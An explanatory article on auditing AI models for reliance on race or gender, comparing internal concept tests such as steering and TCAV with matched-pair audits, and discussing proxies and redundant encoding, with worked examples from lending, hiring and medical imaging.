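# Detecting whether an AI model relies on race or gender: internal concept tests compared with matched-pair audits

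## What does it mean for a model to rely on race or gender?

Banks use statistical models to estimate whether loan applicants will repay, employers use them to rank résumés, and hospitals use them to estimate from an X-ray whether a patient is ill. Many countries forbid basing certain decisions on protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race or sex. Developers therefore usually leave these attributes out of the inputs, but a model may still use them if it can infer them from the other inputs. Researchers check for this in two main ways. An internal concept test finds a signal of the attribute in the numbers a model computes while reaching a decision, and measures whether that signal affects the result. A matched-pair audit compares the model's decisions on cases that differ only in the attribute.

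Internal concept tests and matched-pair audits both assume some answer to what it means for a model to use race. Suppose a bank's model scores every mortgage applicant and the bank approves those above a cut-off. Someone who complains that the model "uses race" may mean that it *encodes* race, so an observer who sees only the numbers inside the model can predict the applicant's race. They may instead mean that the model *relies* on race, so changing an applicant's race, with everything else held fixed, changes the score. Or they may mean only that outcomes differ, with a larger share of White applicants approved than of Black applicants.

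To distinguish these, let z stand for race, x for the rest of the application, h for the numbers inside the model at some stage, and f for the score.

- Encoding: some function g(h) guesses z better than chance.
- Reliance: f(x, z) differs from f(x, z′) for realistic applicants, where z′ is another race.
- Outcome disparity: P(approve | Black) differs from P(approve | White).

Outcome disparity depends on who applies as well as on the model, so a bank that starts advertising in another city can change its disparity without changing the model.

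### Unequal outcomes and unequal treatment

American mortgage lending shows how outcomes can be unequal without reliance on race. Most lenders there run applications through government underwriting software, which is not allowed to consider race or even neighbourhood. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019 and found that the software still recommended denial more often for Black applicants. If lenders had followed its recommendations, the gap in denial rates between Black and White applicants would have been about 9 percentage points. Changing an applicant's race would not change the recommendation, because the software does not use race. The gap comes from the inputs it does use. Black applicants' credit scores were about 40 points lower on average, and their debts were higher relative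 to their incomes. Those differences may themselves have unjust causes, but that is a separate question from whether the software relies on race.

Statistical controls reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, Garcia and Garriga (2026) found that Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be denied than White applicants, after controlling for the lender and the finances visible in public data. Bhutta and colleagues, who had confidential records with credit scores and the software's recommendations, found a remaining gap of 2 points. The studies cover different periods and samples, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the size of an "unexplained" gap clearly depends on what data the researcher has.

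A model can also rely on race without producing unequal outcomes. Suppose a cut-off of 600 would approve 70 percent of White applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants. To equalize the rates, the bank lowers the cut-off for Black applicants to 560, which raises their approval rate to 70 percent. The bank now approves a Black applicant who scores 580 but refuses a White applicant with the same score, so its decision depends on race.

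Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) proved in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that, among rules that keep the gap in approval rates within a chosen limit, the most accurate one sets a separate threshold for each group. Training can push a network towards something similar even when nobody supplies the attribute as an input. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to judge photographs of faces, for instance whether the person was smiling, and penalised them for giving one group more positive answers than another. In 71 of 72 combinations of task and protected attribute, they could read the attribute more accurately from networks trained with a heavier penalty, so the networks had become fairer in their outcomes by getting better at telling the groups apart.

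### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network processes an application in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights fixed during training, adds up the results, usually applies a simple function, and passes on a new list. These numbers, called activations, differ from one applicant to the next, while the weights stay the same. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, has 28 main layers and represents each piece of text at each layer by 3,072 numbers, none of which comes with a label such as "income" or "race".

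If a layer had only two numbers, each applicant would be a point on a sheet of paper. If the points were coloured by race and the two colours formed separate clouds, an arrow from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other would be a concept direction for race. Nobody can draw the points for a layer with 3,072 numbers, but a tester can still find the arrow by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. The tester can then predict a new applicant's race from how far along the arrow the applicant's point lies. Researchers call a classifier that makes such predictions from activations a probe.

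A model can encode race without relying on it. Suppose the final layer of a lending model computes a score from two numbers. The first tracks ability to repay and has the same spread of values in both groups, and the second is +1 for Black applicants and −1 for White applicants. If the score is 3 times the first number plus 0 times the second, a probe trained on these numbers predicts race perfectly, but changing an applicant's second number from −1 to +1 doesn't change the score. Approval rates are also equal, because the score depends only on the first number. If the 0 becomes 0.5, the same change raises the score by 1 point. The probe's result is the same in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the model that relies on race from the one that doesn't. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this limitation to the method itself, because researchers train the probe separately from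 the model, and its success describes the activations, not how the model uses them.

Encoding also happens easily. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, predicted patients' race from chest X-rays about as well with a network trained only on everyday photographs as with one trained to detect disease. The network trained on photographs can hardly have learned to use race in diagnosis, since its training included no medical images.

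A model can rely on race without encoding it at a given layer. Suppose an activation switches on for self-employed Black applicants and salaried White applicants, and half of each group is self-employed. The activation is on for half of the Black applicants and half of the White applicants, so by itself it doesn't reveal race. But changing any one applicant's race flips the activation and changes the score. Glocker and colleagues call a successful probe a necessary condition for showing that a model uses an attribute. That seems right for the network as a whole, since race has to enter somewhere, but not for every layer a tester might choose. A probe may also fail because the test is poor. According to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a probe's accuracy depends on the sample size and on how many inputs carry any demographic evidence, so an auditor with too little data can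 wrongly conclude that a model doesn't rely on race.

Of the three claims, unequal outcomes do imply encoding, but only in a weak sense. If approval rates differ by race, then knowing the decision improves a guess at the applicant's race, if only slightly, so every model with unequal outcomes encodes race in its output, including the mortgage software. But this weak correlation is not the same as a distinct internal signal for race, and it isn't evidence that the model relies on race.

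### Two families of test

An internal concept test changes the model's activations while leaving the application unchanged. The tester derives a concept direction from examples that differ in the attribute. As the model processes an application, the tester adds a multiple of that direction to the activations (steering) or removes it from them (erasure), and records how the score changes. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) describes a version for a bank whose language model labels borrowers as good or bad risks. The auditor obtains a gender direction from separate texts that contain gendered language and removes explicit mentions of gender from the borrowers' profiles. The auditor then sets each profile's activations to a neutral point along the direction, pushes them one way or the other, and averages the effect on the prediction. The tester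 must be able to read and overwrite activations, so the developer must either have published the model's weights or cooperate with the test.

In a matched-pair audit, the tester leaves the model unchanged, submits two applications that differ only in a signal of the protected attribute, and compares the decisions. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, gave five language models 197 simulated mortgage profiles, each once with the line "Race: white" and once with "Race: Black", and asked what interest rate to offer. They ran the models without randomness, so any difference within a pair had to come from that line. One model, Mistral v0.3, changed its answer for 23 percent of the profiles and on average offered the Black applicant a rate 0.14 percentage points higher. An auditor only needs to submit cases and see the decisions, so an outsider can test a model whose weights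 are secret.

The definition of reliance must count only changes in the attribute, or in the model's internal signal for it, that stay within the normal range, because a strong enough push on the activations will alter almost any output. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) shows why this limit matters. The mortgage model it tested, Gemma-3-12B-IT, approved 27.27 percent of applications with typically White names and 27.13 percent of the same applications with typically Black names. Adding 40 times the average internal difference between the two sets at certain middle layers turned nearly all of the tested approvals into denials. This shows that the signal can affect the decision, but not that it does so at the strength an actual change of name produces.

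### Why modern models make the question hard

A tester could check whether an old-fashioned credit scorecard included race as an input and, if it did, vary it. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) points out that tests of explicit use work only where the protected attribute is an input, which it rarely is in modern models. A proxy is an input, such as a postcode, that is statistically associated with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. A model may therefore still have access to race after it is deleted from the application.

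The problem is harder with a language model, because it takes in free text, and nearly anything in a text may be a clue to race or gender, including a name or a college. When Cook and Kazinnik replaced the line about race with a degree from either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, the model Command R still changed its interest rate for 51 percent of the profiles. Brigham Young is also a Mormon university, so the comparison does not isolate race. A lender cannot count on the model's written reasoning to reveal such an inference. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports hiring biases that arose from college affiliations and did not appear in the models' stated reasoning.

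Language models can infer ethnicity and gender from small details in a résumé. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) prepared résumés without names and varied only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models they tested scored between 0.925 and 0.997 at identifying ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 at identifying gender. The researchers chose markers that fit local stereotypes, so ethnicity and gender would presumably be harder to infer from real résumés.

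A model's replies can even depend on writing style, which makes it unclear what changing the attribute would mean. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) rewrote real requests for workplace documents in two styles, one with more of the hedges, tag questions and "we" that linguists associate with women. Requests in that style got plainer and less formal replies. Signing the requests with a man's or a woman's name had no detectable effect. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a probe identified the style with 98.8 percent accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7 percent.

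Suppose that the bank's model treats a hesitant covering letter in the same way. An auditor who swaps names will find no effect, but one who swaps writing styles will. The auditor cannot tell from the decisions alone whether the model treats the style as a sign that the writer is a woman, which might count as relying on gender, or simply responds to hesitant prose, whoever writes it.

That is much of the appeal of looking inside the bank's model, but two questions remain. Can an internal concept test show that the model relies on race or gender, and not just that it encodes them? How do its results compare with those of a matched-pair audit, which measures the decisions directly but covers only the signals the auditor thought to vary?

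## How can a model use an attribute that has been removed from its inputs?

A model trained on a bank's past loans can use a proxy in place of race. Suppose the bank used to charge Black borrowers higher interest, and as a result they defaulted 5 percentage points more often than White borrowers with the same income. The bank lends in two postcodes. At every income level, 80 percent of borrowers in the eastern postcode are Black, compared with 10 percent in the western one. Even if living in the east has no effect on repayment, eastern borrowers will default 5 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 3.5 percentage points more often than western borrowers with the same income.

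An algorithm that learns to predict default from income and postcode will pick up this difference and add 3.5 points of risk to every eastern applicant, even if nobody at the bank intends it or knows about it. If the bank put race back among the inputs, the algorithm would add 5 points for Black applicants and nothing for the postcode. The postcode was therefore a crude stand-in for race. Using it raises the risk estimate for White applicants who live in the east, and gives Black applicants in the west the same low estimate as their White neighbours.

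### Redundant encodings

The bank could delete the postcode too, but that helps only if few other inputs are associated with race. This problem is called redundant encoding. The name goes back to Dwork and colleagues (2011), who listed "discrimination based on redundant encoding" among unfair practices in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They meant replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice, and gave redlining, the refusal of services to whole neighbourhoods, as a familiar example. They also warned that years of online activity might contain a person's group "holographically", spread through the whole record. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, used the term for any way of predicting a protected attribute from other features, and concluded that leaving the attribute out is ineffective for this reason.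 Redundant encoding is a property of the inputs, so finding it does not show whether a model's activations also encode the attribute.

Some arithmetic shows why deletion can fail. Suppose that half of the applicants are Black and half are White, and that each of several yes/no inputs matches race 60 percent of the time: 60 percent of Black applicants answer yes and 60 percent of White applicants answer no. One such input is a poor guide to race. With three, a majority vote is right whenever at least two of them match, which happens with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, provided that the inputs are independent within each group. For any odd number k of inputs, the probability is

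Σ C(k, i) × 0.6^i × 0.4^(k−i), summed over every i greater than k/2,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of k. This comes to about 85 percent for 25 inputs and about 98 percent for 101. Deleting 20 of the 101 lowers it only to about 97 percent. A credit model does not have to hold a vote to benefit from this, since a formula that gives each input a small weight adds them up in much the same way.

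Real inputs are rarely independent. Income, savings and the value of a car, for example, overlap. If the 25 inputs are really five facts, each recorded in five ways, the vote is right only 68 percent of the time, and recording each fact in more ways would not improve it. Real inputs can also be more revealing than those in the example. A single surname may reveal as much as dozens of weak clues, and some inputs are informative only in combination. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of the language someone speaks at home, which is a much stronger sign of being an immigrant when the country is also known. How much information about an attribute remains after deletion therefore has to be measured for each kind of data.

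### How much do real data reveal?

Medical images are the strongest case for redundancy. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms from several hospitals. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tested some of the networks on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data, where the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from such images.

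The researchers then looked for the source of the signal and mostly failed to find it. A hospital that wanted to delete race from these images would therefore have no specific feature to remove. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. A model given age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65, while the image networks exceeded 0.95. Removing bone density information made little difference. Cutting out any one square of a three-by-three grid also had little effect, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole image. Some race information remained even when they shrank the X-ray to 4 by 4 pixels.

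Other kinds of medical image may reveal less about race. Duffy and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained models that could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but the models predicted race less accurately and did not transfer well to another institution. Their experiments suggested that the networks were predicting race from other characteristics that differed between the groups. This is a reason not to assume that every medical image reveals race, though it does not overturn the X-ray results.

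The best evidence on ordinary records comes from *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict race from the records of 5,178,620 American patients, mostly from family doctors. Its initial inputs were race probabilities derived from each patient's name and neighbourhood. Adding some 1,200 features, including age, marital status, insurance, allergies, vital signs and 1,000 diagnosis codes, raised the AUC only from 0.893 to 0.907, with every racial group counting equally. The researchers had chosen many of the diagnosis codes because they were associated with race, so the test, if anything, favoured finding redundant encoding.

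This result does little to support the idea that many small clues add up to certainty. Cheng and colleagues point out that this idea assumes independent features, and the features in a health record are correlated. But names and neighbourhoods were already informative for most patients, so the result offers little reassurance to a bank that deletes race and keeps addresses. They were much less informative for small groups. Using them alone, the model identified only 7 percent of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. It is also hard to guess which inputs matter. Cheng and colleagues cite an analysis of Boston mortgage applications in which the usual inputs for pricing credit predicted race better than postcodes did.

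Job applications fall between images and records because they mix separate fields with free text. Tan and colleagues, who had planted cultural markers in nameless résumés, found that the listed languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped to reveal gender. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether removing the language clue would be enough to hide ethnicity. They wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. All the versions listed only English and differed only in a closing passage about community work and interests. Nine language models identified the intended background (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese) about 76 percent of the time. Every model was right every time when the clues were explicit, but success ranged from 9 to 69 percent across models when the clues were faint.

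The same models showed no detectable preference when Chen and Xiao asked them to screen the résumés. Any common effect of background across the models was smaller than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. However, most of the models shortlisted every candidate, so the shortlisting decisions could hardly have revealed any bias.

A language model can also add a proxy that was not in the applicant's information. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German résumés from the same 30 anonymous profiles, changing only the name. They then deleted the names, neutralised gendered job titles and trained a simple classifier on the remaining words. It identified the gender of the deleted name with 82.5 percent accuracy for ChatGPT's résumés and 87.7 percent for Gemini's. Much of the difference between men's and women's résumés came from one word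 choice. The models wrote *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, more often for women, while for men ChatGPT more often wrote *Fachmann* and Gemini *Profi*. The classifier did little better than chance at identifying whether the name was German or Turkish. On average it used only five to seven words for these two models, so a firm could probably remove much of the gender signal by standardising the vocabulary.

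### When does using a proxy count as using race?

None of these results shows that a model relies on what it could infer. When race is not an input, changing it while keeping the inputs fixed cannot change the score, so the bank's postcode model would pass any test that did only that. Whether it should pass depends on what counts as using a proxy. Tschantz compared the definitions in use and found no agreement.

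The loosest definition of a proxy for race is any input correlated with race. Postcode and income both qualify, as does nearly everything else about a person. Tschantz objects with the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The allele is associated with race, but a doctor uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia because the allele causes the disease. It would be odd to call that discrimination by proxy, however strong the correlation.

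Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, therefore look at the model's calculations. They require an intermediate quantity that is strongly associated with race and that also influences the decision. They measure the association on a scale from 0 to 1:

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z),

where X is the intermediate quantity, Z is race and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is high only when X predicts race and race also predicts X. To measure influence, they replace one person's X with that of another person chosen at random, and count how often the decision changes. This is itself an internal test, though they applied it to decision trees and similar models, whose steps a program can list one by one, and not to neural networks.

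If the bank's two postcodes have the same number of borrowers, living in the east has an association of about 0.25 with race. If 40 percent of the Black borrowers and 58 percent of the White borrowers earn more than the median, earning more than the median has an association of about 0.01 with race. With a threshold of 0.1, the postcode would count as a proxy and income would not, but the definition doesn't set the threshold. It also doesn't determine whether a proxy is acceptable, which Datta and colleagues leave to human judgement. They deleted gender from census records of about 48,000 people and trained a decision tree to predict income. The tree first split people by relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife", and they judged that this use would probably be inappropriate. In a Japanese credit dataset, the tree first split applicants by whether they had a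 job. This was also associated with gender, but they thought a lender might have a good excuse for using it.

An auditor who examines a model's internals can catch a bank that hides its use of race. Suppose the bank refuses applicants from mostly Black postcodes, but evens out its approval rates by approving some people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably turn the loan down. Approval rates no longer differ by race, but the model still sorts postcodes by race as a step in its decision. Datta and colleagues also proved that no definition based only on how outputs depend on inputs can meet four plausible requirements at once, because a model's use of a proxy can cancel out in the overall function. They acknowledge that their own method can miss a large number of weak proxies that matter only together, a case close to the majority vote over 101 inputs.

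Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a diagram of what causes what. A proxy is something that race affects and that people have decided should not affect the prediction. A model is free of proxy discrimination if *setting* the proxy to a different value, with its consequences following through, leaves the distribution of scores unchanged:

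P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′,

where R is the score, P is the proxy and "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to merely observing people who already have that value.

Deleting a proxy such as the postcode satisfies the definition only when the proxy does not affect the other inputs. Suppose that moving someone to the east lowers their income by $5,000, because there are fewer jobs nearby, and that the model adds 2 points to the score for every $1,000 of income. Even if the bank deletes the postcode, moving east still lowers an applicant's score by 10 points through income. To satisfy the definition, the bank must keep the postcode as an input and use it to add 10 points to eastern applicants' scores.

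Under this definition, income matters only if somebody labels it a proxy, in which case any score that rises with income is discriminatory. Kilbertus and colleagues also offer a stricter rule, which forbids every causal path from race to the score unless it passes through a "resolving" variable, meaning one whose dependence on race people accept as fair. They illustrate the idea with a dispute over admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone who regards choice of department as resolving will see no discrimination in that gap. Similarly, a lender may regard income as resolving, while a critic who blames the income gap on discrimination may not. The researchers proved that it is generally impossible to tell from data on inputs, outcomes and predictions whether a model breaks the stricter rule, because two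 different causal diagrams can produce identical data.

Requiring a causal path from the attribute also excludes some proxies that people would want to count. In an example from Tschantz, an employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical costs asks whether applicants are willing to gather shopping carts. The question works as a proxy because good health causes both the willingness and low medical costs, even though neither causes the other.

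According to Tschantz, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) count a practice as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness comes at least partly from its link to the protected group. For example, an insurer might learn that an applicant belongs to a Facebook group for people with a genetic risk of cancer. Membership predicts claims, but it probably wouldn't in a model that already included the genetic risk. The bank's postcode input also counts as a proxy under this definition, since its weight drops from 3.5 points to zero once race is an input. Income should keep most of its weight, because people of every race repay loans out of income.

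An auditor can use that comparison as a test by training the model with and without race and checking which weights are smaller when race is included. But the bank needs to know its customers' race, and Cheng and colleagues note that many lenders do not collect it or are not allowed to. The result can also depend on the training method. Tschantz explains that if two inputs are identical, a common form of regression gives each a weight of 0.5 when both are included, but gives either one a weight of 1 when the other is left out. Each input then looks like a proxy for the other.

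### Inputs that predict both race and repayment

Income is the hard case because it is associated with race, but a high income is also a good reason to expect repayment. Suppose the bank trains its model without race, and income receives a weight of 2 points per $1,000. With race included, the weight falls to 1.8. On Prince and Schwarcz's account, about a tenth of income's weight came from its link to race, and the rest from its link to ability to repay. It seems more accurate to report that proportion than to classify income as either a proxy or not. Tschantz likewise treats proxy discrimination as a matter of degree, with no firm cut-off.

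Even the proportion depends on accepting default as the outcome to predict. In the bank's records, Black borrowers defaulted more often because the bank had overcharged them, so an input could predict default accurately and still pass on the effects of past discrimination. Adding race to the model separates the effect of income from that of race, but the model still can't distinguish borrowers' ability to repay from the effect of their loan terms.

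Better measurement can sometimes reduce the problem. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) predicted whether intensive-care patients were Black or White from four vital signs, with an AUC of 0.74 in groups matched for age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Oxygen saturation was the most informative sign, and a hospital model can hardly do without it. Hospitals usually measure it by shining light through a finger, and skin colour can distort the reading. When the researchers used saturation measured directly from arterial blood, together with heart and breathing rates, the AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.72 for the finger sensor. Some of the racial information had therefore come from the sensor, and a better measurement could remove it while still giving the model the patient's oxygen level.

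A lender has no reference measurement for checking income, as a hospital has in an arterial line for checking a patient's readings, and this affects both ways of testing its model. If a matched-pair audit changes only the applicant's stated race, it holds income and postcode fixed and misses any influence race has through them. If the audit also changes income, any difference it finds may only reflect the model's preference for applicants who can repay. An internal concept test has a similar problem, because a concept direction derived from Black and White applicants may capture the difference in their incomes along with any signal for race.

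## How does a concept sensitivity test work, and what did it find about gender and race?

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known internal concept test, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It measures whether shifting a network's internal activations slightly towards a concept, such as "female", would raise the network's score for an answer, such as "apron". The tester defines the concept with examples, so an auditor could test for race even if the bank had deleted it from its forms.

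### From examples to a score

The tester collects one set of inputs that show the concept, such as photographs of women, and a second set of random inputs. The tester runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's boundary is a straight line if the layer has two activations, a plane if it has three, and the equivalent flat surface if it has more. The concept direction is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the concept's side. For closely related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, Kim and colleagues train the classifier on one concept against the other.

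The next step is to work out how the score for a class would respond to a tiny step in that direction. Let h be the activations that an input x produces at the chosen layer, f(h) the class score that the rest of the network computes from them, and v the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of that input is

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [f(h + εv) − f(h)] / ε = ∇f(h) · v.

The gradient ∇f(h) is a list with one number for each activation, giving the rate at which the class score rises as that activation increases. Multiplying each number by the matching entry of v and adding up the results gives the sensitivity. The TCAV score is then the share of inputs with a positive sensitivity:

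TCAV = (inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (all inputs in the class).

A score near 1 means that a small step towards the concept would raise the class score for almost every input, and a score near 0 means it would raise the class score for almost none. Testers usually take 0.5 to mean that the concept has no consistent influence.

Suppose that one layer of a lending model has two activations, the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the class is "approve". For four approved applicants, the calculation is:

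| Applicant | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, −0.5) | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.5) | −0.28 |
| B | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.38 |
| C | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.14 |
| D | (−0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × 0.2 | −0.08 |

Two of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5.

Unlike steering and erasure, a concept sensitivity test doesn't change the activations. It measures the slope of the class score at each applicant's current activations, which describes the effect of only a tiny step. The difference between a typical man and a typical woman may be much larger, and the class score could level off or reverse over that distance. A positive sensitivity is therefore weaker evidence of reliance than an actual change in the output.

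### Ruling out chance

Any two sets of inputs will produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random examples each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. They halve the usual significance threshold to allow for multiple tests, and discard concepts that fail. Other papers use fewer repeats, such as *E-TCAV (2026)*, which used 30 with a threshold of 0.05.

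A concept can pass this test with a score very close to neutral. If 500 runs give an average of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045. The average is more than four standard errors from 0.5, which is highly significant, even though only slightly more than half of the inputs have a positive sensitivity.

The test also assumes a baseline of 0.5, but a meaningless direction can score far from that. If all four applicants had the gradient (0.5, 0.1), every direction would score exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, point out that this happens in a network's last layers, where only linear steps remain and the gradient is the same for every input. They don't use TCAV in those layers, and in other layers they compare the concept's scores with those of directions trained on random data instead of assuming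 a baseline of 0.5.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability (2021)* reports that the original t-test gave false positives for every concept considered, because it underestimated how much meaningless directions vary. The paper proposes a permutation test instead. The tester shuffles the labels that mark which examples show the concept, trains a new direction, and repeats this 500 times to see what results meaningless labels produce. This test gave no false positives on the same concepts.

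### What the test found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". For "ping-pong ball", the results supported an earlier finding that networks associated the class with people of a particular race, and the signal was stronger in layers closer to the output. Neither network had gender or race among its labels, so these were early quantitative signs that image classifiers could learn such associations from their training data.

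To check the method, the researchers needed a case where they knew roughly what a network was using. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. In one training set every caption was correct, and in each of the others a different share of the captions were random words, so a network could learn to recognise the object, the caption or both. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where any network that depended on captions would do badly.

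The TCAV scores closely matched these results. The networks still recognised cabs without captions, and the cab image had a higher TCAV score than the caption. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions did better on uncaptioned pictures and had higher TCAV scores for the cucumber image. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. They identified the more important concept only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

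Kim and colleagues had no comparable check for gender and race. They did not replace the woman in a picture of an apron with a man to see whether the label changed. They found that the score for "apron" tends to rise along a direction that separates pictures of women from other pictures, but this doesn't show how many labels, if any, depend on the person's gender.

Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, tested TCAV on networks with a known gender bias. They trained five networks to distinguish doctors from nurses, with a different mix of men and women in each training set. TCAV picked up the bias but misjudged its size:

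| Men among training doctors | Average accuracy gap between men and women | TCAV score of "male" for doctors | TCAV score of "female" for doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19.4 points | 100% | 54% |
| Three-quarters | 3.7 points | 96% | 57% |
| Half | 2.0 points | 89% | 82% |

The first two networks have similar TCAV scores, although the accuracy gap is five times as large in the first. Both genders score high in the balanced network, so a high score for "male" is not by itself a sign of bias. The scores for nurses are harder to interpret. In the network trained only on male doctors and female nurses, "male" scored 98 percent for nurses, almost the same as for doctors. TCAV tests one class at a time, but the label depends on which class has the higher score. If a step towards "male" raises both class scores, its effect on the label depends on which rises more.

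TCAV can also reveal bias in language models. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) tested a toxic-comment classifier that its developers had already trained to reduce bias related to identity terms. They defined concepts with short sentences, such as "Muslims are" followed by a neutral adjective, and measured each concept's effect on the classifier's output for 1,000 random tweets. Neutral statements about gay people, trans people, Muslims, immigrants or Black people had high TCAV scores for toxicity, but those about women or disabled people did not. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, the scores stayed high even when the adjectives were positive.

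These results concern people mentioned in a text and don't show how the classifier treats writers from different groups. Nejadgholi and colleagues checked TCAV against changes in the classifier's output, using sentences that began with "They are" and named no group. Adding a very negative sentence to a tweet raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.22 on average, and the concept's TCAV score was 0.87. In their version of TCAV, the concept's direction is the average of the activations for the concept examples, and a meaningless concept scored 0 instead of 0.5.

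A mixture of very negative and very positive sentences raised the probability by 0.11, yet its TCAV score was only 0.01. The researchers see this as an advantage of TCAV, since the mixture is not a coherent concept. But an auditor whose examples are too varied could also get a score near the baseline and miss a real effect.

Gender can also be easy to detect in a model's activations without having much effect on its output. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) examined two models that grade spoken English, one from recordings and transcripts and the other from transcripts alone. In one layer of the model that uses recordings, a linear classifier identified the speaker's gender with 85 percent accuracy. The researchers measured the effect on the grade by the angle between the concept direction and the gradient. On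 their scale from 0 to 2, 1 means a right angle and therefore no effect, lower values mean the concept raises the grade, and higher values mean the concept lowers the grade. The value for "female" was 1.02.

In the transcript model, "female" had a value of 1.11 in a layer with 20 activations, which suggests a slight effect against women. But two random directions in a layer of that size typically miss a right angle by about 1/√20, or 0.22 on this scale, so the result could easily be chance. The direction was also poor, since the classifier identified gender with only 52 percent accuracy. A direction for native speakers of Dutch showed a much stronger effect in the same layer, with a value of 0.52. But human examiners had graded Dutch speakers an average of 0.82 points higher than other candidates on a scale from 0 to 6, so the direction may reflect better English rather than a preference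 for Dutch speakers.

### Size and stability

The TCAV score ignores the size of each effect because it measures only the share of applicants whose scores would rise. It would be 1 if a step towards "female" raised every applicant's score by a millionth of a point, but 0.5 if the step raised half of the scores by 10 points and lowered the rest by a hundredth of a point.

*Best of both worlds (2021)* describes a network that identified whether bars in an image were vertical or horizontal with 100 percent accuracy on test images. The colour of the bars was irrelevant to the task, but TCAV found it significant in two of the network's three layers. The sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but TCAV could not show this because it counts only their signs. In another experiment, with written tags planted in pictures, *Visual-TCAV (2024)* found high TCAV scores for both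 the tags and the objects in networks that depended on them to different degrees.

Kim and colleagues noted that testers could use the size of the sensitivities instead. *Visual-TCAV* proposes a measure based on their size, and *CEBaB (2022)*, a benchmark for methods that explain language models, uses the raw sensitivities in place of the TCAV score. For the four loan applicants, the average sensitivity is 0.04, so a step towards the concept slightly favours approval on average. An average can hide large effects in opposite directions, so an auditor would also need to check the individual values.

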